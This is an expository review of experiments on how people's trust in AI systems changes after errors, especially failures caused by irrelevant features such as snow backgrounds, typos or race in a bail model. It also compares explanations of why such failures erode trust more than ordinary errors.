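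Easy errors did affect participants' answers to a questionnaire. Before and after the experiment, participants responded to statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The change in their answers was 0.09 points less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). This is weak evidence because the researchers used a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The statements were also about AI in general, so they measure something broader than trust in the diagram tool.

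The researchers then looked for groups of people who reacted differently. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid much less than those who had seen five hard ones, by roughly 10 cents judging from the reported statistics. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. After five easy errors, participants who rarely or never followed AI also bid 9 cents less than those who followed it more closely.

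This finding was exploratory and came from 63 comparisons, although the researchers corrected for making so many. The 9-cent difference also has a surprisingly small standard error of about 1 cent, similar to the main comparisons, even though it involves only a fraction of the participants. This may be because the analysis treated several bids by the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

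### Why the results differ

One simple explanation that would reconcile these experiments is that easy or strange errors change what people believe but not what they do when money is at stake. The questionnaire and the bids in the diagram experiment fit this pattern. The parenting experiment fits it less well, because trust, expected accuracy and the choice of link all moved in the same direction. But choosing a link cost nothing, and participants could have free articles instead. Bidders had to put a price on the tool, and they had just seen a summary of how often it failed. That may have led them to focus on the number of errors.

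The visibility of errors explains the result of the classification experiment better than it explains the others. Participants in that experiment overlooked many of the hard mistakes, which made the classifier seem more accurate. In the mathematics and diagram experiments, the researchers revealed whether each attempt had succeeded. The effect of easy mistakes was smaller in these experiments, modest for mathematics and too small to detect for diagrams. Visibility could account for some of the effect in the target-detection experiments, where people can spot a miss more easily when the target is easy to see.

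The experiments also differed in how surprising the easy errors were. On average, 9% of adults failed the easy mathematics problems that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. The diagrams covered a much narrower range of difficulty, since most people could draw seven boxes as well as three, given a little more time. Failing on the simpler of two simple diagrams is less bizarre than recommending baby food to someone buying a car seat.

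Average bids might also hide two opposite reactions. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on the five simplest of ten diagrams and succeeded on the five most complex could sensibly bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving the average about the same. Users of the target-detection aid apparently didn't reason this way, since they distrusted it on difficult trials after it failed on easy ones. But participants in the diagram experiment saw the examples in increasing or decreasing order of difficulty, which made the pattern easier to spot.

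Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing how well a tool matches users' expectations from how clearly users understand what it can do. People readily rely on calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, because they know what to expect. In the diagram experiment, easy and hard errors both formed a clear pattern, so participants may have been equally sure of what the tool could do in both cases. On this account, an odd pattern of errors puts people off mainly when it keeps them from predicting the next error.

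Familiarity with AI is another plausible explanation. Only 24% of the people who judged ChatGPT's mathematics in late 2023 said they had interacted with AI in some capacity, compared with 36% to 38% in the parenting experiment in the summer of 2024. By the time of the 2026 paper on diagrams, many users had probably heard that AI could fail at simple things. The result for people who rarely followed AI fits this explanation, but reading about AI is not the same as using it. The experiments also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show how much changed because people became more familiar with AI.

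### Errors tied to unusual characters

Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up that would come much closer to testing a folk theory of relevance. It would vary both how easily people could spot the pattern behind the errors and whether the errors fell on easy or hard tasks. In one version, the tool would fail when a diagram's labels contained unusual characters, and in another it would fail at random. The researchers would also describe the pattern to some participants.

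Most people would probably expect an accent or stray symbol in a label not to affect how the boxes are connected. But few would work out that these characters caused the failures, just as hardly anyone in the feed-ranking experiment thought of counting commas. Without an explanation, the failures would look random to participants. Anthis and colleagues expect such hard-to-spot patterns to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do, because users would not know when to depend on the tool. A drop in bids would then reflect uncertainty about the next result, whether or not anyone objected to the characters' influence.

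The participants who receive an explanation are therefore the most informative. Suppose one group learns that the tool fails on unusual characters and another learns that it fails on complex diagrams. Both groups see the same number of errors, with the same consequences, then bid on simple diagrams with ordinary labels, where neither fault applies. If uncertainty alone lowers reliance, the two groups should bid about the same, because both know that the tool will work. Lower bids from the group that learned about the characters would suggest that the irrelevant cause itself had damaged trust, perhaps by making people wonder what else could make the tool fail.

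## What happens to trust when users learn that a model relied on an irrelevant feature?

Users who notice that a model relied on an irrelevant feature usually say they trust it less, but they don't always stop following its answers. Researchers test this by keeping a system's answers the same and changing the explanations people see, which often highlight the parts of a picture or text that supposedly influenced the answer most. Everyone sees equally accurate answers, so a difference in trust is unlikely to come from the number of mistakes.

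### The snow behind the wolves

The researchers who trained the wolf program showed ten photographs, with the program's answers, to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the program had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the program to work well in the real world, explained why, and guessed how it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations that showed the program was relying on snow, and answered the questions again.

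| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the program | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least seven students must have stopped trusting the program, but the published totals don't show whether any began to trust it. If seven lost trust and none gained it, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If nine lost trust and two gained it, the figure would be about 6.5%.

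The experiment also had no control group, which could have looked at the photographs again without explanations. Hearing the same question twice may suggest to people that their first answer was wrong, and they might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help.

The students were unusual because they had studied machine learning and knew that a program that detects snow will fail elsewhere, which other users may not know. The program was also unusual because the researchers had made it bad on purpose, and 17 of the 27 students distrusted it before they saw any explanation.

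The same researchers suggested that a sensible reason can protect trust after a mistake. When Google's Inception network labelled a picture of an acoustic guitar as an electric one, the explanation highlighted the fretboard. They argued that this explanation would increase trust because it showed that the network wasn't behaving unreasonably, but they did not test the idea on users.

### Sensible and senseless highlights

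*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) compared sensible explanations with senseless ones. The researchers showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated classifier. The labels were 95% accurate for some students and 70% accurate for others. At each level of accuracy, one group saw no explanation, another saw red boxes around features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and a third saw boxes around the background or plain patches of fur. The researchers drew the boxes by hand and revised them until people in a preliminary test clearly recognised which ones were sensible.

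Afterwards, the students predicted whether the classifier would be right about each of 50 new photographs, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen senseless boxes expected it to get fewer photographs right than the other groups did. Their percentage estimates were also lower, although only the difference from the group that saw no boxes was statistically significant. Showing sensible boxes did not raise students' expectations compared with showing none.

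Overlooked mistakes might explain the result of the experiment with sentences about jackets and laptops, but they are unlikely to explain this one, because almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog. The students may not have been wrong, however. Nourani and colleagues describe the low figures as underestimates because they were lower than the accuracy the students had observed. But someone who thinks a classifier relies on grass has good reason to expect it to do worse on new photographs. This interpretation fits the finding that the type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in the errors of students' predictions about new photographs, but only 13% for their direct estimates.

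The experiment also cannot show that an irrelevant cause makes a *failure* more damaging to trust. The senseless boxes appeared with both correct and wrong labels, and most labels were correct. Students may have lost confidence because of the mistakes, or because the classifier so often seemed to be right for a bad reason.

The effect of a senseless explanation may also depend on how accurate the system is. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) analysed responses from 286 people who labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that had influenced the classifier most, some on four random words, and the rest saw no highlights. The table gives participants' average scores on a trust questionnaire.

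| Classifier's accuracy | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights clearly reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy. With the most accurate classifier, they reduced trust no more than faithful highlights did, and users had little trust in the least accurate one whichever highlights they saw. Overall, accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to how a classifier behaves when it makes several mistakes. If so, a failure might lead users to notice an irrelevant feature they would otherwise have ignored.

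### Race and gender in a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani found a much larger difference when they asked 41 law students whether they would trust a bail model enough to deploy it. The model used race and gender, which law students had wanted left out, and ignored earlier jail stays and missed court dates, which they had wanted included. One group saw the model's actual rules, and each of the other three saw a different simplified explanation of it.

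| What students saw | Included race and gender | Included jail stays and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| An explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| An explanation | No | No | 70% |
| An explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's answers because other features carry some of the same information. For example, the wolf program's snow rule and the muzzle rule disagree on 21 of the 100 photographs in the earlier table. If someone explained the snow rule as a muzzle rule, the disagreement L(E, B) would be 0.21, and the explanation's fidelity, defined as 1 − L(E, B), would be 0.79. If every animal with a long muzzle stood on snow and no other animal did, the two rules would always agree, so L(E, B) would be zero and the fidelity perfect, even though the explanation named the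 wrong feature. The three bail explanations had fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%, too close together to explain the differences in trust.

The researchers say that the most favourable explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as its actual rules did. That ratio is fragile because the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing its actual rules were probably one student in a group of 11. If one more student in that group had trusted the model, the ratio would have been roughly half as large. The broader pattern is more secure, since about one student in ten trusted the model when race and gender were visible, compared with about eight in ten when they were not.

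This difference reflects moral as well as predictive judgments, because people asked whether to deploy the model can object to its use of race and gender on either ground. Law students would probably also consider whether using them was legal. The students mainly cited race and gender in their reasons, but they could have had either objection in mind. To test predictive relevance alone, the researchers would have needed a feature that people consider irrelevant but morally harmless, such as the number of letters in a defendant's name.

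The results also suggest that using a prohibited feature affects trust more than ignoring a desired one. When an explanation left out race and gender, 70% of the students who saw it trusted the model, even though it also left out the desired features, earlier jail stays and missed court dates. Under the strict rule that Lakkaraju and Bastani assumed, none of these students should have trusted it. Adding the desired features to an explanation that included race and gender made almost no difference to trust.

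### Highlights that people do not question

Irrelevant highlights had no reliable effect when Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. There were about 83 people in each group, and most groups also saw a guess from a well-trained model. In three of the groups, a coloured map showed which parts of the photograph had supposedly mattered most:

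- One group saw the model's own map, which focused on the eyes, wrinkles, mouth and nose.
- Another saw a map from a second model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had lightened or darkened according to the person's age. This map often marked the background as well as the face.
- The third saw random patches around the edge of the photograph.

All three groups saw guesses from the same well-trained model. The researchers measured trust as the distance in years between a participant's guess and the model's. This distance did not differ significantly between the maps, or between any map and no map, even when the model's guesses were poor. The misleading maps also did not significantly reduce trust in additional groups that were told nothing about the model's accuracy.

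The experiment was large, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Within the margin of error, the random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, which the researchers acknowledge could be sizable. The measure is also crude, because it counts someone who would have guessed 40 anyway as fully trusting a model that guesses 40. The speed-dating experiment described earlier avoided this problem by recording each participant's first estimate before showing the AI's.

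Participants often did not see the maps as a problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how easy to understand and reasonable the maps were, giving averages of 5.37 for the model's own maps, 5.05 for maps that often marked the background, and 4.71 for random maps. Some people noticed problems but still went along with the model. One did so because the ages sounded mostly correct, despite writing that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features".

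Chu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that misleading maps do not automatically put users off. They provide weaker evidence about users who realise that a model relied on the background, because many of these participants apparently saw nothing wrong. The boxes on the cats and dogs were easier to judge because the researchers had dropped or redrawn any that people did not clearly see as sensible or senseless.

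### Wrong explanations of good driving

People can also lose trust because an explanation is false, even if it mentions only factors that would be relevant. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people simulated drives in an autonomous car. Each participant watched nine traffic situations three times. The car drove identically each time, but the explanation on its dashboard and loudspeaker changed. The examples in the table come from a scene in which the car brakes for a pedestrian, and the figures are averages over 24 situations.

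| Explanation | Confidence in the driving (0–10) | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 5.16 | 4.59 | 36.5% |
| Wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.68 | 3.48 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.84 | 2.71 | 16.0% |

All the differences between these conditions were highly statistically significant. The researchers were surprised that wrong explanations reduced confidence in the driving itself, since the driving was always good. Participants may have reasoned that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist sees badly and might drive badly next time. Among explanations that described a wrong action, confidence was about 0.45 points lower when that action would have caused a crash.

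A cyclist in the road is a good reason to brake, so these errors do not violate a folk theory of relevance. The experiment shows that a bad explanation can reduce trust in good behaviour, but it does not show whether an irrelevant reason would do as much damage as a false one. The repeated videos may also have made the wrong explanations unusually easy to recognise, since participants could compare them with correct ones they had already heard. A passenger in a real car would hear only one version.

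### Flaws in a language model's reasoning

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which should make a bad reason easier to spot than a patch of colour on a photograph. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each participant saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

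| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Trust fell by about one point out of seven when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. It fell less when a step was missing, but that drop was also statistically significant. People find omissions harder to notice, which may also help explain why so many law students accepted a bail model that seemed to ignore a defendant's record. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw.

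Participants who reported an error in flawed reasoning trusted the system much less than those who missed it, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12. Those who missed the flaw trusted the system about as much as people who saw intact reasoning. The comparison between those who reported the flaw and those who missed it wasn't controlled, because people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors or reported them more readily. The researchers also asked about errors before they asked about trust, so participants probably examined the reasoning more carefully than most users would.

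A model's reasoning can also persuade people to accept an answer they cannot check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people eight hard science and mathematics problems each, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The published results imply the following acceptance rates in four of the five groups.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
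|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But the table suggests they mainly made people more willing to accept right answers, and only slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. Arguments on both sides helped people reject wrong answers. With only 25 people in each group, many of these differences could be due to chance.

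Neither experiment told people that a model had relied on something irrelevant. Palod and colleagues point out that a language model's stated reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it may not reveal this reliance either. If typos changed a chatbot's medical advice, the chatbot could discuss the patient's symptoms sensibly in its explanation and never mention the typos.

### Rejecting the reasons but following the answers

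People can object to a model's reasons and still follow its answers. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. In some conditions the model used the applicant's gender, and in others it used their university, which sometimes revealed their gender because it was a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

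Participants who saw gender in the chart were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair than those who saw only its predictions. But they also predicted that fewer women would repay, which brought their decisions closer to the model's biased ones. When the chart showed the university instead, participants' decisions shifted in the same direction without any reliable change in how fair they thought the model was.

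Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Participants may also have thought gender was unfair but informative. The researchers had added gender to real loan records and linked it to repayment, and participants who saw the charts made more accurate predictions.

In the experiment with tweets, stated trust and behaviour matched for one classifier but not for another. Random highlights reduced both stated trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy and reliance on it. When participants and this classifier had both mislabelled a tweet, those who saw random highlights corrected the label 19% of the time, compared with 9% for those who saw influential words highlighted and 5% for those who saw no highlights.

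With the most accurate classifier, however, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to change a correct label to one of the classifier's wrong ones. They did so in 6% of possible cases, compared with 17% for people who saw random words highlighted and 36% for those who saw influential words highlighted. These percentages are imprecise because each participant had at most about one chance to make this mistake with such an accurate classifier.

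The difference between tasks may depend partly on whether people have anything better to rely on than the model. They can judge a tweet themselves, so they lose little by overruling a classifier that highlights random words. Guessing ages is harder. Participants without help were off by an average of 10 years, while the model was off by 8.5, so even someone who thought its highlights were absurd had a reason to use its guess.

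## Why would these failures count for more than ordinary errors?

Irrelevant-feature failures could reduce trust more than ordinary errors do for at least five reasons. They may be stronger evidence that a system is unreliable, discredit how it reaches its answers, leave users unsure which cases are safe, surprise people more, or look like wrongdoing. Several of these explanations could apply to the same failure, but they imply different ways to restore trust, so experiments can separate them.

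| Explanation | Why trust falls | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Good systems hardly ever fail like this | A long run of correct answers |
| Process | Earlier correct answers may have had the same bad cause | Correct answers in cases where the irrelevant feature points the wrong way |
| Predictability | The user can't tell which cases are safe | Learning exactly when the feature causes failures |
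| Surprise | The failure was unexpected and easy to remember | Time, as the memory fades |
| Morality | Using the feature was wrong | Evidence that the system never used it |

### Inference about reliability

After a failure, a user can infer what kind of system would produce it. Dreyfuss and Raux formalise this reasoning in their ability model, which resembles the models that examiners use to score standardised tests. The model assigns each person or AI system a single level of ability and each task a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

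Another assumption of the model is that failures are most revealing on easy tasks and successes on hard ones. For example, if a strong student fails 2% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student fails 20% and 90%, the weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy problem but only 1.5 times as likely to fail a hard one. The strong student is four times as likely to solve a hard problem but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one.

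These comparisons are likelihood ratios. Let p(θ, δ) be the chance that someone of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ, and let θ′ be a higher ability than θ. As tasks get harder, neither of these ratios may fall:

- for successes, p(θ′, δ) / p(θ, δ)
- for failures, (1 − p(θ′, δ)) / (1 − p(θ, δ))

For the two students, the first ratio rises from 1.2 to 4 and the second from 0.1 to 0.67. The paper prints the condition for failures reversed. This appears to be a mistake, because the prediction that easy failures do more damage holds only if the ratio rises, as it does in the logistic curves that examiners commonly use.

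Human projection affects how difficult a user thinks a task is. Dreyfuss and Raux define this perceived difficulty as λ times the difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times the difficulty for the AI, where λ is between 0 and 1. A user with a λ of 1 judges the AI's tasks entirely by how difficult they are for humans.

The ability model is about tasks, but users can reason the same way about the causes of failures. Typos rarely confuse competent people, so a user may assume that they rarely confuse competent systems. Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system is reliable (odds of 9 to 1) and holds the following beliefs about how often systems fail.

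| | Ordinary error | Irrelevant-feature failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in a reliable system | 5% | 0.1% |
| Rate in an unreliable system | 15% | 5% |
| Odds that the system is reliable after one failure | 9 × (5 / 15) = 3 to 1 | 9 × (0.1 / 5) = 0.18 to 1 |
| Probability that the system is reliable | 75% | About 15% |

Here, a single irrelevant-feature failure lowers the probability more than three ordinary errors would (to 25%) but less than four would (to 10%).

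The loss depends on the ratio between the two rates, so a rare failure can be uninformative. If the user knew that even good systems sometimes fail because of typos, they might put the rates at 2% and 5%. One such failure would lower the probability from 90% to 78%, a slightly smaller drop than an ordinary error causes. If the reliability explanation is right, the extra loss should shrink as users learn how good systems fail. This fits the exploratory finding by Anthis and colleagues that easy errors lowered bids mainly among people who rarely followed AI.

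The size of the loss also depends on what researchers ask. In the example, a reliable system is right 94.9% of the time and an unreliable one 80% of the time. The user first expects 93% accuracy, which falls to 91% after an ordinary error or 82% after an irrelevant-feature failure. After the irrelevant-feature failure, researchers would therefore measure a drop of 11 percentage points if they asked about expected accuracy, but 75 points if they asked how likely the system is to be reliable.

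Each correct answer should help trust recover, because reliable systems answer correctly more often. The user would return to 90% after seven correct answers in a row following the ordinary error, or 23 following the irrelevant-feature failure. Participants in the game described earlier never saw such a run, because the AI was still wrong about 30% of the time. So this explanation could still hold, even though their bets hardly recovered over at least 40 questions.

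Because the ability model has only one scale, success or failure at one kind of task changes the user's expectations for every other kind. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 people, who repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should attempt a mathematics problem and then saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

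About half of the participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. In their final policy, after 60 choices, 34% of this group chose the AI for both kinds of problem, and 55% found the best policy. Among the others, who saw the AI described as a neutral "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. The error in this experiment was relying on AI too much, but the result suggests that people generalise less from one kind of task to another when a system seems less human. If so, a plainer presentation might also limit how far distrust spreads after a strange failure.

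The experiments with mathematics problems and the parenting chatbot support the reliability explanation for errors on easy problems and for unreasonable errors. To test it for failures involving irrelevant features, researchers would need to ask users beforehand how often they think good and bad systems fail in each way. If the explanation is right, users who see the largest difference between good and bad systems in how often they fail this way should lose the most trust after such a failure.

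### Inference about process

Learning that the program relied on snow gives a user a reason to doubt the answer "wolf", but no reason to think that the animal is a husky. In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher Pollock (1994) calls this kind of counter-evidence an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt the connection between a conclusion and the evidence for it. A rebutting defeater, by contrast, is a reason to think that the conclusion is false.

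His example is an object that looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe it is red. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on the object can no longer rely on its appearance, but the light is no evidence that the object is another colour, since red things also look red in red light. The discovery about the snow undercuts the program's answer in the same way, whereas a ranger who recognises the husky rebuts it.

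The discovery also undercuts the program's earlier successes. On 79 of the 100 invented photographs described earlier, a rule based on the animal's muzzle would have given the same correct answer as the snow rule. A user who saw those correct answers could reasonably have concluded that the program recognised wolves by their anatomy. The answers no longer support that conclusion once the user knows that snow alone would have produced them. An ordinary error adds one failure to the count without undercutting the earlier successes.

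*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly distinguishes two sources of trust. One of them, intrinsic trust, comes from a model's decision process. To gain it, the user has to understand how the model actually reasons and find that this matches their prior beliefs about how it should reason. The paper's example of such a belief is that the number of commas in a text should not affect any decision. Someone with no idea what good reasoning about a task looks like can't gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is.

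Extrinsic trust comes from evidence about the model's behaviour, much as a patient might trust a doctor because of a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, results from real use or performance on a test set. In each case the user is trusting the evaluation, which is informative only if its cases resemble the ones the user will face later.

If users think the background should not matter, learning that the program relies on snow rules out intrinsic trust. The effect on their extrinsic trust depends on where they use the program next. Someone who will photograph animals only in the same valley can still rely on the old test results, because snow will still indicate wolves there. Someone who moves to a region where wolves and huskies are equally likely to stand on snow has almost no reason left to rely on those results. The process explanation therefore predicts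 that trust will fall much further for new settings than for familiar ones.

It also predicts a loss of trust when the program has made no mistake, since a correct answer based on snow reveals the same process as a wrong one. More correct answers in the old setting should not restore trust, whereas under the reliability explanation any correct answer helps. To regain trust, the user needs to see the program recognise wolves on grass and huskies on snow.

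In Pollock's account, if other evidence defeats an undercutting defeater, the original reason supports the belief again. This also predicts that a user who learned that the explanation software had highlighted the wrong part of the photograph should regain their earlier trust immediately, without seeing any new answers from the program.

Some evidence fits this explanation. Students had less confidence in the wolf program after learning about the snow, and in the classifier of cats and dogs when it came with senseless boxes, although the answers were the same. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant separately rated their trust in its performance, process and purpose. A fault in the plant affected the process rating most, which suggests that people can infer something about how a machine works from a fault.

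The age-guessing experiment fits this explanation less well, but many of its participants apparently saw nothing wrong with the random highlights, so the highlights would have given them no reason to trust the AI less.

### Lost predictability

Two equally accurate programs can differ greatly in how much checking they require. Suppose each labels 100 photographs and gets ten wrong. One program's mistakes all fall among the 20 blurred photographs, so a user who checks those 20 will find every mistake. The other program's mistakes are scattered at random, so checking 20 photographs will find two mistakes on average, and the user has to check all 100 to be sure of finding all ten.

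An irrelevant-feature failure can leave a user less sure when the system will make mistakes. Someone who believed that sharp photographs were safe learns that the background can also cause a mistake, and may then wonder about collars, shadows and the time of day. A patient who discovers that typos changed a chatbot's medical advice may likewise wonder whether their spacing and capital letters affect it.

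Research on older machines suggests that trust depends heavily on predictability. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered operators' trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. When a fault persisted, trust declined until operators understood and learned to work around it. People also relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

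The predictability explanation therefore implies that telling users exactly when a feature causes failures should restore most of the lost trust. This conflicts with the process explanation, which holds that users lose trust because they learn that the program relies on snow. To test the two, researchers could show all participants the same misclassified husky and tell only half of them about the snow. The predictability explanation implies that the informed half will trust the program more on photographs of animals on grass that resemble those it has already handled well, whereas the process explanation implies that they will trust it less, because they have learned that it doesn't look at the animal.

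Lee and See also describe a finding that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently, which suggests that distrust can stay within clear boundaries. Chatbot users, however, see a single system, with no visible division between the parts that handle spelling and those that handle medicine. Distrust after a failure caused by a typo may therefore spread further than distrust of a faulty pump controller did, although the controller studies did not test this.

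Anthis and colleagues explained their bidding results by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*, and the distinction applies here too. Alignment is how well a tool's pattern of ability matches the user's prior expectations, and clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can do. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | The user knows when errors occur | The user does not know when errors occur |
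|---|---|---|
| **Errors match expectations** | The program fails on every blurred photograph | The program fails on some blurred photographs, for no visible reason |
| **Errors violate expectations** | The program fails on huskies in snow, and the user has learned this | The program fails because of pixel patterns that nobody can see |

Alignment makes clarity easier, because users can generalise from fewer examples when a tool behaves as they expect. But clarity can also come from long experience, or from a strange pattern that is very easy to notice. If clarity matters most, the known snow fault should reduce trust less than the unexplained failures on blurred photographs, even though relying on snow is the stranger fault.

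The diagram experiment did not vary clarity, so it cannot test this prediction. Anthis and colleagues originally hypothesized that surprising errors would make people less certain about the tool, and that uncertain people would bid less because they dislike risk. The second step does not follow for a single diagram. Someone who is sure the tool succeeds half the time and someone who thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 30% or 70% both have a 50% chance of winning the reward. A dislike of risk alone gives them no reason to bid differently. That would require a dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, or a concern that the tool might fail on several diagrams in a row.

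The bidding game also did not show participants the tool's results until the end of the study, so they could not spend time checking and correcting them. That time is probably the main drawback of unpredictable errors. An experiment that charged people for each check would test the predictability explanation better.

### Surprise and memorability

People may also react to the surprise itself, whatever they conclude about the system. Lee and See argue that trust is partly emotional, and that emotions alert people when events depart from expectations. They note that a gap between what an operator expects and what a machine does can undermine trust even when the machine performs well. Trust also tends to follow a machine's worst behaviour more than its average, perhaps because bad moments are easier to remember.

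A failure that people think good systems rarely produce will usually also surprise them, so the effect of surprise is easy to confuse with an inference about reliability. Varying the timing of a warning can separate the two. Suppose two users see a chatbot fail because of a typo, and both receive the same accurate warning that this can happen, one before the failure and the other afterwards. If they reason carefully from the same evidence, they should end up with the same opinion of the chatbot. But if surprise causes the loss of trust, the user warned afterwards should trust it less, and that user's trust should recover as the memory fades, even if they never use the chatbot again.

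The most direct evidence about expectations comes from a 2022 online experiment, reported by Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* The 218 German-speaking participants, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, judged how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They read each applicant's CV, saw an algorithm's suitability score, and gave their own score from 0 to 100%.

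The researchers had based the correct scores on the judgments of six graduate students in industrial and organisational psychology. The algorithm's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Participants saw the accurate and inaccurate scores in separate blocks, in random order. After each applicant, they said on five-point scales whether the algorithm had given a score they expected and how much they trusted it. They rated its competence at the end of each block.

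| Average response | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1–5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1–5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence of the algorithm (1–5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's | 14.7 points | 26.9 points |

Hunsicker and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The inaccurate scores were 0.62 points more unexpected than the accurate ones, and each point of unexpectedness went with 0.72 points less trust. The product of these, 0.45 points, accounts for the whole 0.44-point fall in trust. The result for perceived competence was similar. For the distance between the participant's score and the algorithm's, unexpectedness accounted for 5.3 of the 12.3 points, or about 43%.

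The researchers suggest that the rest of the effect on distance may reflect anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Another, simpler reason is that distance would grow even if nobody's reliance had changed, because a participant who ignored the algorithm and gave every applicant the correct score would match the accurate scores and be far from the inaccurate ones.

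The mediation result is weaker evidence than it looks from the figures, because the researchers changed their model after preregistering it. Their original model had perceived competence as the step between accuracy and trust. While writing the paper, they decided that violated expectations made more sense as that step. They report the change openly and give a theoretical reason for it, but the mediation is best treated as exploratory.

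The mediation analysis also cannot establish that surprise caused the loss of trust, because the researchers controlled how accurate the scores were but not how unexpected participants found them. Participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together, right after scoring the applicant. Someone who disagreed with the algorithm would probably have called its score unexpected and also reported low trust. If both answers only express disagreement, the analysis will show full mediation even though surprise did not affect trust. Distrust could also lead people to describe a score as unexpected. To show that expectations cause the loss of trust, researchers would have to change them directly, for example by warning half the participants that some scores would be too low.

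Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had raised or lowered each score: work experience, education, final grade, English and skill with office software. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well, and one chart showed an above-average final grade as a strong disadvantage. The researchers hoped participants would notice such mistakes by comparing the chart with the CV.

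Instead, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not (p = 0.003). The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate. People who saw the charts also rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. Hunsicker and colleagues conclude that simply being given an explanation may have convinced participants. This comparison was also exploratory, although they had mentioned the possibility in their preregistration.

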